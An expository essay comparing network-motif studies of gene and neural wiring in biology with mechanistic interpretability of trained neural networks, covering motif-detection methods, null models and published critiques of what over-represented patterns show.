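# What the study of network motifs in biology teaches about reverse-engineering trained neural networks

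## Gene networks, nervous systems and trained networks as things to reverse-engineer

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs in a network significantly more often than in randomised versions of it. Starting in 2002, systems biologists, who study how genes, proteins and cells act together, catalogued such patterns in bacteria, yeast and nervous systems. They hoped to explain a large network as an assembly of small circuits, each simple enough for a person to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks from their internal parts, have since adopted the word "motif" and use methods much like the biologists'. They look for repeated patterns, disable components to see what fails, and cut networks down to the part that does a given job. Both groups start from a working system and have no blueprint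 of it. Organisms never had one, and engineers write only a trained network's general layout and training procedure, not the solution that training produces.

### Three kinds of wiring diagram

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, a step called transcription, and then usually building a protein from the copy. Transcription factors are proteins that raise or lower the rate of transcription by binding to the DNA near a gene and either helping the copying enzyme to start or obstructing it. Conditions in and around the cell affect whether they can bind. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for instance, makes its lactose-digesting proteins in quantity only when lactose is present and glucose, its preferred food, is scarce. A repressor blocks the genes until a molecule derived from lactose binds to it and weakens its binding to the DNA. An activator binds near the genes and promotes transcription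 only when glucose is scarce.

Transcription factors are products of genes, so one gene can regulate another. A transcription network is a directed, signed graph of this regulation. It has an arrow from gene X to gene Z whenever the protein made from X changes the transcription of Z, marked plus if transcription increases and minus if it decreases. The graph doesn't show how a gene combines its inputs. If X and Y both repress Z, and either is enough to shut it off, then Z is active only when both are absent, as in a NOR gate. If it takes both repressors to shut Z off, the gate is different but the graph is the same.

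A neural wiring diagram, or connectome, is the same kind of object, with neurons as nodes and synapses as arrows. Each arrow's sign shows whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. The standard example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons in its usual adult form. Anatomists traced its connections in electron micrographs, which show where a synapse is and which way it points, but its sign mostly has to be determined from other evidence.

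In an artificial neural network, the "neurons" are numbers. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, passed through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A positive weight excites and a negative weight inhibits, so the network too is a directed, signed graph, with a known strength on every arrow. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on examples.

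Current language models use a layout called the transformer. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and ordinary neurons, which work on each position separately. Each head calculates how much weight every earlier position should have for the current one, then adds in a blend of their vectors using those weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer adds to the same running total, a head in the second layer can influence a neuron in the twentieth directly, as well as through any layer in between.

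Researchers often prefer to describe this activity in terms of features, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that represent something identifiable, such as a curve in an image or the name of a city. An attribution graph is a diagram that connects features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the AI company Anthropic on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train an auxiliary network to restate the model's neuron activity as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. They then run a single prompt, fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt, and estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They drop the weak contributions to make the graph small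 enough to read.

An attribution graph applies to a single prompt, and each new prompt has its own graph. In a transcription network, by contrast, biologists draw an arrow between two genes if the link operates under at least one of the conditions they have tested.

### The engineer who would not look

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, begins his 2019 essay *Book Review* by recalling a talk he heard. A biologist had used a genetic algorithm, a computer search that imitates mutation and selection, to evolve an electronic circuit. He showed it to a colleague in electrical engineering, who refused to analyse it because it "was not designed to be understandable by humans." The speaker thought all biology was like this, in that one can list an organism's parts and simulate them, but there may be nothing further to understand.

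It is reasonable to expect evolved and trained networks to be hard to understand. An engineer's circuit is readable largely because engineers deliberately keep functions apart, reuse standard parts and write labels. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and training favors low error, but neither favors clarity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that trained networks were inscrutable "black boxes".

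Wentworth once held this view too, about both organisms and deep neural networks. He gives as a major reason for changing his mind the textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* by Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. Alon grants that evolution works by random tinkering, but argues that it converges again and again on a small set of circuit elements that follow general design principles, so that biological systems "contain an inherent simplicity". In *All in the network family*, a news item on his group's work, Alon says "We're very much inspired by engineering" and explains that to understand a device, one breaks the problem up.

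Wentworth draws two kinds of evidence from the book. The first is statistical. *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors and 4,500 protein genes, and mutation can easily make any factor regulate any gene. Yet the real network looks nothing like a random one, and a few small patterns appear far more often than they would by chance. The second is that very few designs can do some jobs. Cells have to work despite molecular noise, and mechanisms that look wasteful turn out to make this possible.

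A cell senses an outside chemical through receptors on its surface. The number of receptors varies by chance, and in the obvious design a cell with 20% more of them registers a 20% stronger signal. In real cells, the receptor often both switches on an internal messenger molecule and switches it off again, which seems pointless. In a simplified version, a cell has R receptors, and a fraction p of them has bound the outside chemical. Bound receptors switch messengers on at a total rate a·p·R·U, where U is the amount of messenger that is off. Unbound receptors switch them off at b·(1 − p)·R·T, where T is the amount that is on. When the two rates balance, R cancels and T/U = a·p / (b·(1 − p)), so the steady signal depends on the outside chemical but not on the number of receptors.

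Another case comes closer to supporting the thesis. Wentworth reports from the book that a group searched by brute force through plausible chemical systems for ones that lay out body tissues reliably when the amount of signalling molecule varies. Only a few very small regions of the search space worked, and the systems there all relied on much the same mechanism.

The search result challenges the engineer's view more than the receptor example does. If few designs can do a job, and those few are simple, then selection for performance produces readable structure even when no one selects for readability. The receptor example shows only that an odd-looking structure had a purpose, which the engineer never denied. Every line of tangled code can also have a purpose, and the code is still hard to understand because every line depends on every other. But a textbook collects solved cases and leaves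 out the mechanisms nobody has made sense of, and its network maps contain only the links that experiments have detected.

The argument has another gap when applied to trained networks. In Alon's examples, noise narrows the range of workable designs. Receptor numbers fluctuate, so designs that depend on them fail. A trained network's weights, however, stay the same from run to run. Its inputs do vary, and some training methods deliberately add noise, so a similar pressure may exist, but showing that this pressure leaves only a few simple designs would require separate evidence.

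The first such evidence came from *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, neuron by neuron. They proposed three deliberately speculative claims: features are the basic units of such networks, weights join features into circuits a person can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They found more order than they had expected, including detectors for curves at each orientation. They understood these detectors well enough to set all the weights of a replacement by hand and get largely the same behaviour. This is a strong test, but it covers only one family of neurons in an early layer. They said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

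The credits of *Zoom In* record that Nick Cammarata learned about circuit motifs from two acquaintances and brought the connection with systems biology into the project. A year later, *Zoom In*'s lead author, Chris Olah, set out the wider comparison in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He argues that analogies with biology encourage researchers to study internal details, whereas analogies with physics encourage them to zoom out. Transcription networks and neural networks are both graphs of excitation and inhibition, the first between genes and the second between neurons, so the habits of people who study transcription networks might help those who study neural networks. Olah had once thought the link between artificial networks and brains superficial, but he changed his mind because his own investigations kept finding things neuroscientists had already found. He calls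 the note speculative, says he is a layman in biology and asks readers to treat the analogies with great caution.

### One word, two meanings

The term "motif" changed meaning when interpretability researchers borrowed it from systems biology. In Alon's work, a motif is a wiring pattern that appears more often in the real network than in randomised networks, which serve as the null model. A pattern that appears 500 times is not a motif if the randomised networks also contain it about 500 times. The glossary of *Zoom In* cites systems biology as the inspiration but defines a motif only as a "recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits", with no randomised comparison. Olah and colleagues noticed their examples while reading weights, including families of neurons that repeat one detector at different orientations.

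Both uses are legitimate, and they support different conclusions. Over-representation is evidence that something other than chance produced the pattern, but it doesn't identify the cause. Recurrence alone helps people who study circuits, because they can recognise the second instance faster than the first, though the layout may have made the pattern unavoidable. Writers on biology also blur the two uses. *All in the network family* describes network motifs as recurring circuit elements "that have defined information processing tasks", which leaves out the null model and makes function part of the definition, when biologists still have to find out whether a motif has a function.

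### Where the objects differ

The *E. coli* network in Alon's book has 424 nodes and 519 connections. If every gene could regulate every other and itself, there would be about 180,000 possible connections, so roughly 0.3% of them exist. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them, and ordinary training leaves hardly any at exactly zero. Olah says the classic motif methods do not transfer directly because many of them assume very sparse graphs. Discarding small weights gives a sparse graph, but the patterns then depend on the cut-off, and many small weights may matter in combination. Even for the curve detectors, *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role was not understood.

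Researchers have better access to the parts of a trained network than to those of a nervous system. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah points out that a neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from some neurons, for some stimuli, and has only limited time with each animal. Even a complete connectome would not include the strengths of the connections. In an artificial network, anyone can read every weight and record every neuron's response to millions of inputs. Different research groups can also study the same network and even the same neuron, such as a car detector in InceptionV1 that researchers identify by number. Because InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, its early visual layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

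Large language models have since removed the advantage of size, and full access to a network is not enough to understand it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall that the full map of the worm's neurons and connections was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the map lacked the strengths of the connections and mostly lacked their signs (whether they excite or inhibit). Trained networks are better evidence, because all of this information is available for them and they are still hard to explain.

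Experiments on these three systems take very different amounts of work. A biologist who wants to remove a gene has to construct and grow an altered strain. A neuroscientist can briefly silence chosen neurons by making them sensitive to light (optogenetics), but this takes surgery and genetic modification. An interpretability researcher can overwrite a number in a trained network, run the network again and then restore the number. Researchers routinely run thousands of such tests without damaging the original network.

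The same wiring pattern can do different things in a gene network and a layered neural network because time enters the two differently. A simple model of a gene Z under regulators X and Y is dZ/dt = f(X, Y) − αZ, where f is the rate of production and α is the rate at which the protein breaks down or is diluted as the cell grows. Protein levels take minutes to hours to change. The corresponding neuron, z = max(0, w₁x + w₂y + b), has no time term. Consider a feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y. In a cell, the route through Y is slower because Y has to build up first, and this delay can let the loop ignore a brief signal. In a layered network, x and y are both computed before z, so the same three connections cannot filter out brief signals within one pass. There is also no feedback within a pass. Feedback occurs only when a language model takes its own output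 as new input, one token at a time.

Selection and training both keep what works, but they do it differently. Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, and selection acts on whole organisms through their offspring. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights together. Mutation tends to destroy regulatory links that selection doesn't maintain, so a link's survival is evidence that it is useful, though only weak evidence because links also persist by chance. A useless weight, by contrast, keeps its value unless training includes a penalty that shrinks it. Olah suggests that selection may also happen inside a network, with features acting like genes or like species competing for a niche. On this view, when two circuits supply much the same information, the better one gradually deprives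 the other of training signal. He labels the observation behind the gene comparison as low-confidence.

The last difference concerns the nodes. Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic if it has several unrelated effects; in cats, a single variant produces a white coat and often deafness. Olah compares this to polysemanticity, the tendency of one artificial neuron to respond to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues traced one source of the problem to superposition, in which the network forms a clean car detector, then in the next layer spreads "car" over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This uses fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

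A pleiotropic gene is still a single gene with an agreed location on the chromosome. But because neurons can be polysemantic, researchers have given up the neuron as the unit and look instead for features spread across many neurons, so the nodes of an attribution graph depend on the method used to find them. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, the building blocks of an organism, but caution that cells are well defined, while their own notion of a feature remains fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

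## Counting recurring wiring patterns in cells and nervous systems

Uri Alon's group published its method for finding network motifs in two papers. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, April 2002) applied it to a single bacterial species. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, October 2002) applied it to yeast, the worm *C. elegans*, seven food webs, electronic circuits and the World Wide Web. Sociologists had used related methods to test hypotheses about social networks since the 1970s.

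Shen-Orr and colleagues took the *E. coli* map from a public database and added 35 transcription factors from the literature. Its nodes are operons, runs of neighbouring genes that the cell transcribes together into one piece of RNA. The map had 577 interactions among 424 operons and involved 116 transcription factors. In 58 of the interactions, a transcription factor regulates its own operon. The motif counts exclude these and use the remaining 519 as edges.

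### The detection procedure

The first step is to count how often each wiring pattern occurs. If we ignore which node is which, directed edges can connect three nodes in 13 ways and four nodes in 199. A program goes through every connected group of three or four nodes in the network and records which pattern it forms, based on all the edges within the group. Three nodes with X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z therefore count once, as a feed-forward loop, and not also as the chain X → Y → Z.

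Next, the program builds the null model by swapping edges. It picks two at random, say X₁ → Y₁ and X₂ → Y₂, and exchanges their targets to get X₁ → Y₂ and X₂ → Y₁, unless one of the new edges already exists. In *E. coli*, for instance, the transcription factors Crp and AraC both regulate *araBAD*, an operon for digesting the sugar arabinose. Crp also regulates AraC, so the three form a feed-forward loop. Another transcription factor, ArgR, regulates *argI*, which helps make the amino acid arginine. Swapping the targets of Crp → *araBAD* and ArgR → *argI* breaks the loop, but it doesn't change how many operons Crp and ArgR regulate or how many regulators *araBAD* and *argI* have.

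After many swaps, the wiring is random except that every node has kept its in-degree (the number of incoming edges) and out-degree (the number of outgoing edges). When two nodes regulate each other, the program swaps that pair of edges only with another such pair, which also preserves the number of mutual links. As a check, Milo and colleagues built random networks from scratch with a second algorithm and got the same pattern counts.

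Four-node patterns need a stricter null model. A four-node pattern that contains a feed-forward loop would look over-represented just because the loop is, so the randomised networks must contain each three-node pattern exactly as often as the real network does. The program scores a randomised network by how far its 13 three-node counts are from the real counts. It accepts any swap that lowers the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some swaps that raise the score, with a probability that shrinks over time. It stops when the score reaches zero.

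The last step is to compare the real network with the randomised ones. A pattern's Z-score is its observed count minus its mean count in the randomised networks, divided by the standard deviation of those counts. The formal cut-off instead uses the share of randomised networks that contain the pattern at least as often as the real one. This share must be below 1%, usually judged from 1,000 randomised networks. A motif must also occur at least four times with entirely separate sets of nodes, so that one densely connected region can't produce it alone, and its count must exceed the random mean by more than 10%. Milo and colleagues noted that the method would miss any pattern that matters to the organism but isn't unusually common.

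### Genes, neurons, food webs and chips

In both transcription networks the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan stood out. A bi-fan consists of two regulators that each act on the same two targets. These are the counts for some of the networks that Milo and colleagues examined, rounded as they printed them:

| Network (nodes, edges) | Pattern | Real count | Randomised count | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
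| *E. coli* genes (424, 519) | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes (685, 1,052) | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons (252, 509) | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Ythan Estuary food web (83, 391) | Three-chain | 1,182 | 1,020 ± 20 | 7.2 |
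| | Bi-parallel | 1,357 | 230 ± 50 | 23 |
| Logic chip s15850 (10,383, 14,240) | Feed-forward loop | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| | Bi-fan | 1,040 | 1 ± 1 | 1,200 |
| | Bi-parallel | 480 | 2 ± 1 | 335 |
| Digital multiplier s838 (512, 819) | Three-node feedback loop | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |
| | Bi-fan | 22 | 1 ± 1 | 20 |
| | Four-node feedback loop | 23 | 1 ± 1 | 25 |

In the bi-parallel pattern, X acts on Y and Z, which both act on W. In a three-chain, X acts on Y and Y acts on Z, with no direct link from X to Z.

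Milo and colleagues emphasised the overlap between the motifs of gene networks and those of the worm's nervous system. They suggested that the two kinds of network may face similar design constraints, because both carry information from sensors to effectors. In the worm these are sensory and motor neurons, and in a cell they are transcription factors that respond to chemical signals and the genes that carry out the response. But the worm has only 39% more feed-forward loops than its randomised versions, whereas *E. coli* has nearly six times as many as its own. The pattern that most distinguishes the worm is the bi-parallel, which isn't a motif in either gene network. The worm's map is also partial, because it includes only neurons joined by at least five synapses.

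Food webs, where an arrow runs from predator to prey, gave different results. All seven had the bi-parallel as a motif, which means that two prey of the same predator tend to share a prey themselves. Feed-forward loops, in which a predator eats both another animal and that animal's food, were rarer than expected by chance, so Milo and colleagues inferred that selection works against feeding two levels down. They also reported the three-chain as a motif in five of the seven webs. However, one of the five, Little Rock Lake, had 3,219 chains against 3,120 ± 50 expected by chance, an excess of 3%, which is below the 10% minimum in their own supplement.

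Electronic circuits are a useful check because engineers know what each chip does. Five forward-logic chips all had the feed-forward loop, bi-fan and bi-parallel as motifs, while three digital fractional multipliers had feedback loops and the bi-fan. The motifs therefore sorted the chips by function. But the three multipliers may be one design counted three times. Their size doubles from one to the next, and so does their number of three-node feedback loops (10, 20 and 40), as one would expect if the larger ones repeat the smallest one's unit.

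Random errors in the maps don't seem to threaten the main results. Milo and colleagues added, removed or rearranged 20% of the edges at random and still found the same motifs in each network. Shen-Orr and colleagues got a similar result for *E. coli* with 25% of the connections removed or rearranged. But real gaps are less evenly spread, because biologists study some regulators far more than others, and these tests don't reproduce that bias.

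### What counts as "by chance"

The expected number of feed-forward loops depends heavily on what the randomisation holds fixed. The simplest baseline fixes only the number of nodes, N, and the number of edges, E, and lets the edges fall anywhere. There are N² possible places for an edge, so each edge exists with probability p = E/N². There are roughly N³ ways to choose an X, a Y and a Z, and the three edges they need are all present with probability p³. The expected number of loops is therefore

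N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Alon's textbook gives a baseline count of 1.7 ± 1.3. The mean comes from rounding E/N to 1.2 and then cubing it. The standard deviation is about the square root of the mean, as it is for counts of rare, independent events. The lecture puts the real count at 42, slightly more than the 40 in the 2002 papers, so the Z-score on this baseline is (42 − 1.7)/1.3, or about 31.

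Real regulators are very unequal, however. Most operons regulate nothing, and a few transcription factors regulate a great many. A regulator with 100 targets has 9,900 ordered pairs of targets, and any such pair completes a feed-forward loop if the first target happens to regulate the second. A hundred regulators with one target each use the same number of edges and have no such pairs at all. If every node keeps its degrees, the expected number of loops is roughly

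A × B × C / E³,

where A is the sum over all nodes of out × (out − 1), B is the sum of in × out, and C is the sum of in × (in − 1). These count the ways in which a node can serve as X, Y and Z respectively. When edges fall at random, each sum is about E²/N and the formula gives (E/N)³ again. Hubs make A much larger.

For *E. coli*, the expected number of loops rises from about 2 to 7, and the Z-score falls from about 31 to about 10. The Z-score falls mostly because the standard deviation more than doubles, since a few swaps at a hub can create or destroy several loops at once. The excess over chance shrinks only from about 40 loops to 33. Sources disagree about the standard deviation, but the loop is a motif on any of their figures. Milo and colleagues printed 7 ± 3, while the MIT lecture gives 7 ± 5, which would lower the Z-score to 7. Shen-Orr and colleagues' separate figures for coherent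 and incoherent loops, 4.4 ± 3 and 2.5 ± 2, add up to about 7 ± 3.6 if the two vary independently.

The choice matters much more for the bi-fan. With random edges the expected number is (E/N)⁴/4, where the 4 allows for exchanging the two regulators or the two targets. That is about half a bi-fan in the whole network, against 203 real ones. With degrees fixed, Shen-Orr and colleagues expected 57 ± 14, and with the three-node counts fixed as well Milo and colleagues expected 47 ± 12. So an apparent excess of several hundredfold is really about fourfold, and nearly all of the rest follows from the existence of hubs. (Critics later argued that a fair null model should hold still more fixed.)

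Hubs have little effect on the expected number of self-regulating genes. An edge with a random target returns to its source with probability 1/N, however many other edges leave that source, so a random network should have E/N, or about 1.2, self-regulating genes. *Auto-regulation* (2009), a set of University of Helsinki lecture notes on Alon's book, compares this with 40 in the real network and calculates a Z-score of about 35. Shen-Orr and colleagues counted 58, which would make the excess larger.

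The expected count, (E/N)³, depends only on the number of edges per node, so a random network ten times as large with the same ratio would still contain about two feed-forward loops. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues give the general rule in *Subgraphs in random networks* (2003). In a random network of this kind, the count of a pattern with n nodes and g edges grows as N raised to the power n − g, and the feed-forward loop has three of each. In real networks the count grows with size. Milo and colleagues cut pieces of various sizes out of the *E. coli* network and found that feed-forward loops made up much the same share of all connected triples in each. In randomised versions of the pieces, that share fell sharply as the pieces grew. Large networks therefore tend to have large Z-scores, which is partly why the logic chip's are in the hundreds.

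Density, however, strongly affects the expected count. By May 2011 the known *E. coli* network had grown to 1,037 operons and 2,574 regulations, according to *Topological effects of data incompleteness of gene regulatory networks*. That doubles the number of regulations per operon. The simple formula then predicts about 15 feed-forward loops by chance instead of 2, so the expected count has to be recalculated for each new map.

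### Significance profiles and superfamilies

Z-scores grow with network size, so they are a poor way to compare networks as different in size as a bacterium's and the Web. *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004) instead compared networks by their significance profiles. A network's profile is the set of Z-scores for all three-node patterns, each divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This removes the overall magnitude of the scores and keeps their relative sizes.

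Some seemingly unrelated networks have very similar profiles, and Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues grouped them into superfamilies. One contains the transcription networks of microorganisms. Another contains protein signalling networks, the gene networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons. Power grids, protein structures and geometric networks (in which nodes link to others nearby) form a third. Web links and social networks form a fourth, and networks of which words follow which in different languages form a fifth.

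This revises the picture from two years earlier, in which bacteria and worms shared two motifs and perhaps a set of design constraints. On the finer measure, networks of neurons group with signalling and developmental networks, while microbial transcription networks form a separate group. The proposed explanation is that microbial networks are strongly limited by how fast their components respond. That is plausible, since protein levels change slowly, but the profile itself contains no information about time. The power grids suggest another explanation, which is that networks can share a profile because they are put together in similar ways, even if they perform different tasks. A power grid and a folded protein have unrelated functions, and their profiles are presumably similar because most of the links in both are short.

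The agreement among the microbes is also less impressive than it looks. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter from an online course on biological circuits, plots the profiles of *E. coli*, the bacterium *B. subtilis* and two versions of the yeast network, and the profiles overlap almost perfectly. The feed-forward loop scores about +0.5. Three patterns score about −0.5: one node acting on two others, two nodes acting on one, and the three-chain. The other patterns score close to zero. The chapter presents the three deficits as a finding and raises the question of what problems these patterns might cause in larger circuits.

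But the deficits follow from how the patterns are counted. A node's degrees determine how many pairs of edges leave it, enter it or pass through it, so these totals are the same in the real network and in every randomised one. Each feed-forward loop contains one pair of each kind, and the census counts them as part of the loop instead of separately. Every extra loop therefore removes exactly one of each of the three open patterns. When the loop is the only important closed pattern, the four Z-scores must be equal in size, and scaling turns them into 0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for each open pattern. So the four scores reflect one feature that the microbes share, an excess of feed-forward loops.

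### A whole network in a few symbols

The most practical result of this first stage was a readable drawing of the *E. coli* network. Shen-Orr and colleagues used three symbols, one for the feed-forward loop and two for larger patterns. The first larger pattern, the single-input module, is a set of operons controlled by one transcription factor and no other. The map had 24 of these with three or more operons. Modules of more than 13 operons contained 68 operons in the real network, against 28 ± 7 in randomised ones. The second, the dense overlapping regulon, is a group of operons that share many regulators in different combinations. A clustering program found six, and the operons in each had related biological functions, such as the response to starvation.

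In the resulting picture, over 70% of the operons connect to a single layer of these six groups, and feed-forward loops and single-input modules often hang from the groups' outputs. There are few long chains of regulation. The picture is neat partly because of a drawing convention: a regulator with more than ten targets may appear in several places. This preserves all the information, but a reader who wants to know how the six groups interact has to look for repeated names instead of following lines. The borders between the groups also shift somewhat with the clustering rule. Still, the drawing lets a person take in a network whose 519 arrows would otherwise be too many to follow.

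The null model also kept the group from mistaking the absence of feedback loops for a design rule. The map had none apart from self-regulation, but over 80% of the randomised networks had none either.

Later data gave less support to one early inference. Of the 40 feed-forward loops, 34 (85%) were coherent, meaning that X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y. Shen-Orr and colleagues took this as a sign of functional design. *Analysis of feedforward loops* reproduces data from a 2007 review by Alon in which coherent types make up only about 55% of the loops in *E. coli* and 60% in yeast. Two of the eight possible combinations of signs, one coherent and one incoherent, account for most of the loops in both organisms.

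The counts also helped experimenters choose which patterns to study, and simple models suggested what those patterns might do. A coherent feed-forward loop could filter out brief signals if Z needs both X and Y. In a single-input module, the operon that needs the least regulator would switch on first and off last. Shen-Orr and colleagues thought this might explain why *E. coli* switches on the genes for its flagellum, the rotating tail it swims with, in a definite order. Both guesses are about timing, so a biologist can test them by turning a regulator on and off in living cells and recording when each target gene responds.

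## Disputes over what an over-represented pattern shows

Motif counts can point experimenters to patterns worth testing, and even the method's critics credit it with that. The dispute is about a more ambitious use, in which the count itself serves as evidence of what evolution favoured. The argument has three steps:

1. The pattern occurs in the real network more often than it would by chance.
2. It does so because natural selection favoured it.
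3. Selection favoured it for something it does, so it has a function.

In step 1, "chance" means only what the null model randomizes, which in the standard method is nearly everything except how many links enter and leave each node. Step 2 assumes that only selection could have produced the excess. Step 3 assumes that selection acted on the pattern itself, but it may have acted on something else that produces the pattern as a side effect.

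### A random network with the worm's motifs

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on “Network Motifs”*, built a network that selection could not have shaped and applied the standard motif test to it. They placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and linked pairs at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. They specified no pattern of three or four nodes, and the network had no task to perform. Yet when they compared it with 2,000 edge-swapped versions, the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel all had Z-scores above 2. Milo and colleagues had reported the same three motifs for the worm *C. elegans*.

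Triangles form because nodes link mostly to nearby nodes. If X links to Y and Y links to Z, all three are probably close together, so X and Z are more likely to be linked than two nodes picked at random. Edge-swapping ignores position, so it breaks up the neighbourhoods and their triangles. Neurons in the worm also connect mostly to their neighbours, and the anatomists who traced its wiring suggested in 1986 that this might explain the many triangles they saw.

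Artzy-Randrup and colleagues concluded that the worm's motifs more likely come from local clustering than from selection. Their grid supports the weaker claim that the standard test can't distinguish between these two causes. They had not tried to model the worm realistically, although they were somewhat surprised that the grid reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns reasonably well. A Z-score threshold of 2 is also low compared with the worm's score of 20 for the bi-parallel.

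Their second demonstration used preferential attachment, a growth rule in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. Some researchers had proposed this rule as the origin of hubs in biological networks. When every link ran from the older node to the newer one, the feed-forward loop was always significantly over-represented. When they chose the directions at random, it was significantly under-represented. A biologist who trusted the test would conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in the first network and opposed it in the second, though neither network had undergone selection. The results must differ partly because links from old to new can never form a cycle, so every triangle in the first network is a feed-forward loop. With random directions, about a quarter of the triangles are feedback loops.

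Alon's group replied in the same issue of *Science* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004, *Response to comment on “network motifs”*). According to Sterner's philosophical study of the method, *The Epistemology of Causal Selection*, the group pointed out that the neutral growth process did not reproduce the frequencies of all the motifs. This is a good reason to reject preferential attachment as a complete account of these networks, but a weaker defence of step 2. If a process without selection can produce an excess of even one motif, an excess of that motif isn't proof of selection.

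### How much geometry explains

Itzkovitz and Alon gave a fuller answer in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They too placed nodes on a lattice and let the probability of a link fall with distance, but they calculated the expected number of each pattern instead of simulating one network. Suppose each node links to about k others, all within a neighbourhood of M nodes. Each neighbourhood then behaves like a small random network, which contains about k³ feed-forward loops whatever its size. A network of N nodes has N/M neighbourhoods, so it contains about k³ × N/M loops, apart from a constant factor. After randomisation, the whole network is in effect a single neighbourhood, with only about k³ loops. The same reasoning applies to every pattern with at least as many links as nodes, so all such patterns are motifs in a large enough geometric network.

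This confirms the critics' point in general form, but it also makes the geometric explanation testable, because most real networks have only some of these motifs. Itzkovitz and Alon looked for predictions that hold regardless of the number of dimensions or how steeply the probability of a link falls with distance. One is the ratio of feed-forward to feedback loops. Three one-way links in a triangle can point in eight ways, six of which make a feed-forward loop and two a feedback loop. If only distance determines where links go, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. The full wiring of *C. elegans* has 22 for every feedback loop, and the map of its strong connections (at least five synapses) has no feedback loops.

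So distance can't be the whole explanation. Itzkovitz and Alon then added a preferred direction to the model, to represent the flow of information from sensory neurons, which are mostly in the head, to motor neurons. When this directional bias is strong, the model has almost no feedback loops, like the worm. They also compared two four-node patterns whose nodes send and receive the same numbers of links, so that hubs could not affect the result. The biased model predicts a ratio of 0.8 between the first pattern and the second. The ratio is 0.84 in the full map but only 0.08 in the strong map.

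The biased model thus explains a good deal about the full map, though not its many pairs of neurons that connect in both directions. On the strong map, where Milo and colleagues had counted their motifs, it is off by a factor of ten. Itzkovitz and Alon took this failure as a sign that biological function had shaped the wiring, but they had ruled out only two simple alternatives. For instance, neurons of the same type may also tend to have similar partners, which a lattice of identical nodes can't represent.

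### Two expected counts for one bacterium

The critics in Tel Aviv accepted the group's arithmetic but objected to the interpretation. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, disputed the arithmetic too. They took Shen-Orr and colleagues' map of *E. coli*, agreed that it has 40 feed-forward loops, and generated 1,000 random networks in which every node kept its degrees. These networks averaged 24.1 ± 12.3 loops, giving a Z-score of 1.29. By that figure, the feed-forward loop isn't a motif in *E. coli*, the organism where Alon's group first reported it. Shen-Orr and colleagues had expected only about 7 loops by chance. Konagurthu and Lesk called the gap surprising and got a similar result when they repeated the test by swapping edges, but they did not find the cause of the gap.

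Self-links, by which transcription factors regulate their own operons, may be the cause. Shen-Orr and colleagues left out all 58 of them. Konagurthu and Lesk report 577 interactions in their version of the map, which is the total with self-links included. If they left these in, shuffling would have turned most of them into ordinary links, and 58 regulators would each have gained an incoming link. A feed-forward loop needs a middle node that both receives and sends links, and few nodes in this map do both. Adding dozens of such nodes, some with many targets, could easily triple the expected count. If so, the figure of 7 is the better one, because self-links can't be part of a feed-forward loop in the real network.

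The two sides also counted bi-fans differently. In yeast, one pair of regulators shares 119 targets. Any two of those targets complete a bi-fan, which makes 7,021 by the original definition. Konagurthu and Lesk counted the whole group as one larger module and reserved "bi-fan" for pairs of regulators that share exactly two targets. This reduces the *E. coli* count from 203 to 17, almost exactly the average in random networks. They argued that if the number of such modules is ordinary, the number of bi-fans inside them must be ordinary too. That doesn't follow, because a network with an ordinary number of modules can have unusually large ones, which contain more bi-fans.

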